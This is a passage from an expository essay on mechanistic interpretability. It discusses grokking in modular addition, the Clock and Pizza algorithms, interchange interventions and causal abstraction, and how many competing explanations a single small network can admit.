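Researchers can check a small artificial neural network's answer to every possible question and change any number inside it. This lets them find networks that give the same answer to every question and measure how they differ inside. Nobody can test Bertha on every possible conversation or set the states of her neurons one at a time.

A common task for such networks is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. On a clock with 113 hours, a question is a pair of numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder of their sum after division by 113. A lookup table for the task has one entry per question, or 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. The answer doesn't depend on earlier questions, so the table needs no transcript and can answer any number of questions.

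### From memorizing to computing

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the networks used in today's language models, on 30 percent of the pairs (about 3,830) and kept the rest for testing. The transformer soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on the test pairs rose to near 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

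Before the jump, the transformer and the full table agreed reliably only on the training pairs, but by the end of training they were behavioral twins. Nanda and colleagues report a test loss of 0.00000024, where the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. A single wrong answer among the roughly 8,940 test pairs would make that average at least 0.00007, so the transformer must have answered them all correctly.

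Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network does this:

1. It places each number on a circle, representing a by cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113.
2. It combines the two numbers using the identity cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.
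4. It adds up the scores for five values of k, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would then score 0.998. A wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores worse on others, so adding the scores from several circles widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the network's output scores except the waves at the five frequencies, and the loss fell by 70 percent. When they instead removed the ten patterns of neural activity that carry these waves, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

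They also removed the five frequencies from the output scores of earlier versions of the network, which showed how much its answers to the training pairs depended on the circles at each stage:

| Epochs | Training pairs | Test pairs | Effect on training pairs of removing the five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Become correct | Mostly wrong | Small |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Correct | Mostly wrong | Grows steadily |
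| 9,400 to 14,000 | Correct | Become correct | Large |

During the middle stage, the network kept answering the training pairs correctly while it shifted from recalling memorized answers to calculating them. Testing only those pairs would not have revealed the change.

Damage has effects like those in Gareth Evans's example of speakers who store either whole sentences or separate words. Erasing one entry of the table removes one answer, but removing a frequency changes the scores for nearly every pair, because the same few waves contribute to all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly contrasts a memorizing model, which can use unrelated parameters for each pair it has seen, with a model that has learned the rule and reuses one operation for all of them.

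This difference has little to do with size. The dimensions that Nanda and colleagues give imply that the transformer has about 227,000 adjustable weights, or about eighteen for each entry in the table, so a condition that favored the smaller system would favor the table here.

Memorizing and computing may not be entirely separate either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined simpler networks trained on modular addition with so many wrong labels that the networks got only 0.40 percent of answers right. Their weights still contained waves in roughly the right relation to one another, and idealized networks built from those waves got 95.8 percent right. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. But because the idealized networks leave out everything else in the originals, they show that the pattern was present, not that it had much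 influence on what the originals did.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Two networks can also generalize perfectly and still calculate differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, using 80 percent of the 3,481 possible input pairs for training. They compared two networks in detail. Model B was an ordinary transformer, in which a mechanism called attention sets how much weight each input receives. In Model A, they fixed the attention so that it didn't depend on the inputs.

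Model B uses essentially the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It places the two input numbers on a circle and adds their angles, which requires multiplying quantities from the two inputs, and attention makes that possible. Model A uses a method Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle but then takes the point halfway between them, which usually lies inside the circle.

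On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the line through the center that passes halfway between 12 and 1. The midpoints of 12 and 1 and of 4 and 9 lie on the same line, the second on the far side of the center. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore only needs to find which line the midpoint is on, and it can do this with absolute values instead of multiplication. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the center, which is on every line.

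The two methods give these scores to a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| × cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

For the right answer, the Clock's score is always 1, while the Pizza's is 1 if the two numbers are the same and about 0.03 if they are nearly opposite on a circle of 59. Model A makes up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

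Zhong and colleagues used several measurements to tell the networks apart. Gradient symmetricity compares a score's sensitivity to a small change in the internal representation of a with its sensitivity to the same change in that of b. The two are equal if the score depends only on the midpoint of the representations. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the difference between a and b almost determines the score of the right answer, and higher if it doesn't. They also removed everything except three circles from the networks' representations of numbers.

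| Measurement | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle, Model A got only 32.8 percent of the pairs right, and it failed completely at certain differences between a and b. Model B's accuracy didn't depend on that difference.

The two models are behavioral twins if only the highest-scoring answer counts as output, but not if the scores count too, just as a table of Bertha's words without her pauses wouldn't be her twin. Distance irrelevance can be calculated from the scores alone, so it is a behavioral measurement under the broader definition of output. Gradient symmetricity measures an internal disposition, because it concerns how the scores would change if an internal representation changed.

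Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with different amounts of attention and kept only those that got every validation pair right. Networks with little attention tended to use the Pizza, and those with more tended to use the Clock. Some may have used both at once. Only about a third of the successful one-layer transformers represented the numbers as circles. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves.

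Later researchers disputed whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied all the neurons that belong to one representation as a single entity. They concluded that both types of network implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common method in both, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors.

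These findings show that Models A and B can differ at a fine grain and match at a coarser one. They are consistent with Zhong and colleagues' measurements, because the two networks still respond differently when someone changes their internal representations.

It isn't clear that individual neurons are the right unit for comparing networks either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same periodic calculation concentrated in a few neurons or spread across nearly all of them, depending on the training rule. Its researchers could also redistribute a trained network's outgoing weights without changing its accuracy on the test pairs. This changed the network's organization if each neuron counts as a part, but the organization may not have changed if the parts are the periodic waves in the calculation.

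### Copying a value from one run to another

Recording a small part of a system's interior can be enough to distinguish it from another system that behaves identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a recurrent network of four noisy units with a feedforward chain that has exactly the same input-output behavior at a chosen delay, so no number of behavioral trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four does so after about four. In some of these networks, however, recordings reveal only the combined reliability of the unrecorded units, not the reliability of each.

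A recording also can't show what a value does. In the ring counter, p has the same value after every history as b, the twos digit in the two-bit counter, so a recording of only p or only b can't show which machine it came from. The two machines behave differently when someone changes the value.

Researchers who study neural networks do this with an interchange intervention. They choose a part of the network and an algorithm that might describe what the network does, and then test whether the part plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables:

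1. They run the network on a source input and record the value of the chosen part.
2. They run it on a different input, called the base, but give the part the value recorded from the source run.
3. They let the network calculate everything that depends on this value.
4. They make the same substitution in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree.

Suppose the algorithm is two-digit binary counting, the base run begins with 1, 0, and the source run begins with 1, 1. In the algorithm, the twos digit is 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run. Copying it into the base run turns a count of one into a count of three, so the next 1 should produce an output of 1. Without the substitution, the output would be 0. The four machines from the counting example behave as follows:

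| Machine | Copied from the source run | Output after one more 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-bit counter | b | 1 |
| Ring counter | p, q or both | 0 |
| Wheel | Position | 0 |
| Lookup table | Any cells of the transcript | 0 |

Only the two-bit counter passes, so this one test separates it from its behavioral twins.

The theory behind such tests is causal abstraction. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effects as intervening on the corresponding parts of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory, which requires an alignment that assigns parts of the network to the algorithm's variables. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines the usual measure of success, interchange intervention accuracy, as the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

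Like any sample of tests, this measure can't cover every case. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score supports the alignment for the input pairs researchers tried, but doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

Causal abstraction also doesn't determine the level of detail at which to describe a network. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that the set of a network's input-output pairs is a causal model with two nodes, the input and the output, and that this model abstracts the network. All networks with the same input-output behavior share that abstraction. At the other extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) remarks that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. An informative result therefore has to come from a level between these two, which the researcher has to choose.

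### How much the alignment may do

One variable may involve many neurons, so treating single neurons as parts is too strict for many networks. A method called distributed alignment search therefore looks for a rotation of a layer's activity that gives each variable its own coordinates. It exchanges the values there and rotates the activity back.

The ring counter passes the test if it is described by p and by whether p and q differ, instead of by p and q, because "p and q differ" behaves exactly like a. In the base run, p is 0 and q is 1, so they differ. An engineer who copies p = 1 from the source run and keeps them different also has to set q to 0. The ring counter then has a count of three and outputs 1 after the next 1. This change of coordinates isn't a rotation, so distributed alignment search doesn't allow it. Whether the ring counter has the two-bit counter's organization thus depends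 on whether a fact about two switches counts as the state of a part.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible change of coordinates, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite.
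- Every layer of the network keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network's layers can be matched with the order of the steps in the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

A lookup table shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose the counter's table has received 1, 0, 0, 0 in the base run and 1, 1, 0, 0 in the source run. An engineer wants to combine the units digit from the base run with the twos digit from the source run, which makes three. He writes 1, 1, 1, 0 in the transcript, and the table outputs 1 after the next 1, as the counting algorithm predicts. But he had to count the 1s in both transcripts to know what to write, so his rule for rewriting transcripts supplies the count that the two-bit counter stores in its digits.

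Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in neural networks. One task was to complete a sentence that mentions Juana and Kristi and has Kristi giving something away, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has an internal variable for the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With sufficiently complex alignments, interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100 percent for the largest model throughout its training. It was perfect even for models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. For the random models, the algorithm's success must come largely from the alignment, which had been trained to produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

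These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But the theorem proves only that a perfect alignment exists, not that anyone could learn one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested an alignment on names that hadn't appeared during its training, its accuracy was low. They suggest judging alignments partly by how well they generalize, the same test that separated the memorizing transformer from the computing one.

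Another remedy is to allow only linear alignments, which include rotations. In the largest model, linear alignments came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own improvement at the task. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the restriction in general, because some networks seem to encode information nonlinearly. The restriction may also be too loose. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear alignments can find features that imitate a proposed variable by linking causally unrelated features. With a more flexible alignment, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

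An intervention may also put a network in a state it never reaches on its own. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to use only values that arise in the model. Even then, copying a value from one run into another can produce an unusual combination of states. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), whether such a combination is harmless depends on the claim the intervention is meant to support. Chalmers's requirement covers all combinations of the parts' states, so a test of it has to include some unusual ones.

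### Several explanations of one network

Restricting the alignment doesn't guarantee a single result. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, the operation in the two-bit counter's rules. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

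Méloux and colleagues tested two such algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm. They then worked in the opposite order, first looking for circuits (subsets of the network's neurons and connections) that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

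As the number of neurons in each hidden layer grew from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction was no longer significant beyond four operations.

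All these alignments connect variables with groups of neurons, not with arbitrary functions of the whole network. So a network can have more than one organization even if its parts must be physical components, as Chalmers requires. Chalmers can accept this, since he thinks a physical system implements many computations at once. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view, on which several explanations are acceptable if each predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. Having several organizations is a problem for anyone who wants an experiment to identify the one algorithm a network really uses.

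A claim that a system lacks a certain organization faces a different difficulty, because it has to hold for every permissible way of dividing the system into parts. The counter's lookup table fails the interchange test whichever cells of its transcript an engineer copies, which settles the matter if parts have to be cells or groups of cells. But if any rule for rewriting the transcript counts as changing a part, the table can pass some of the same tests. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) avoids this choice by taking the parts as given, and examines which changes of representation preserve an abstraction. Someone who wants to use interventions to exclude the table can't avoid the choice, because the result depends on what counts as a part.
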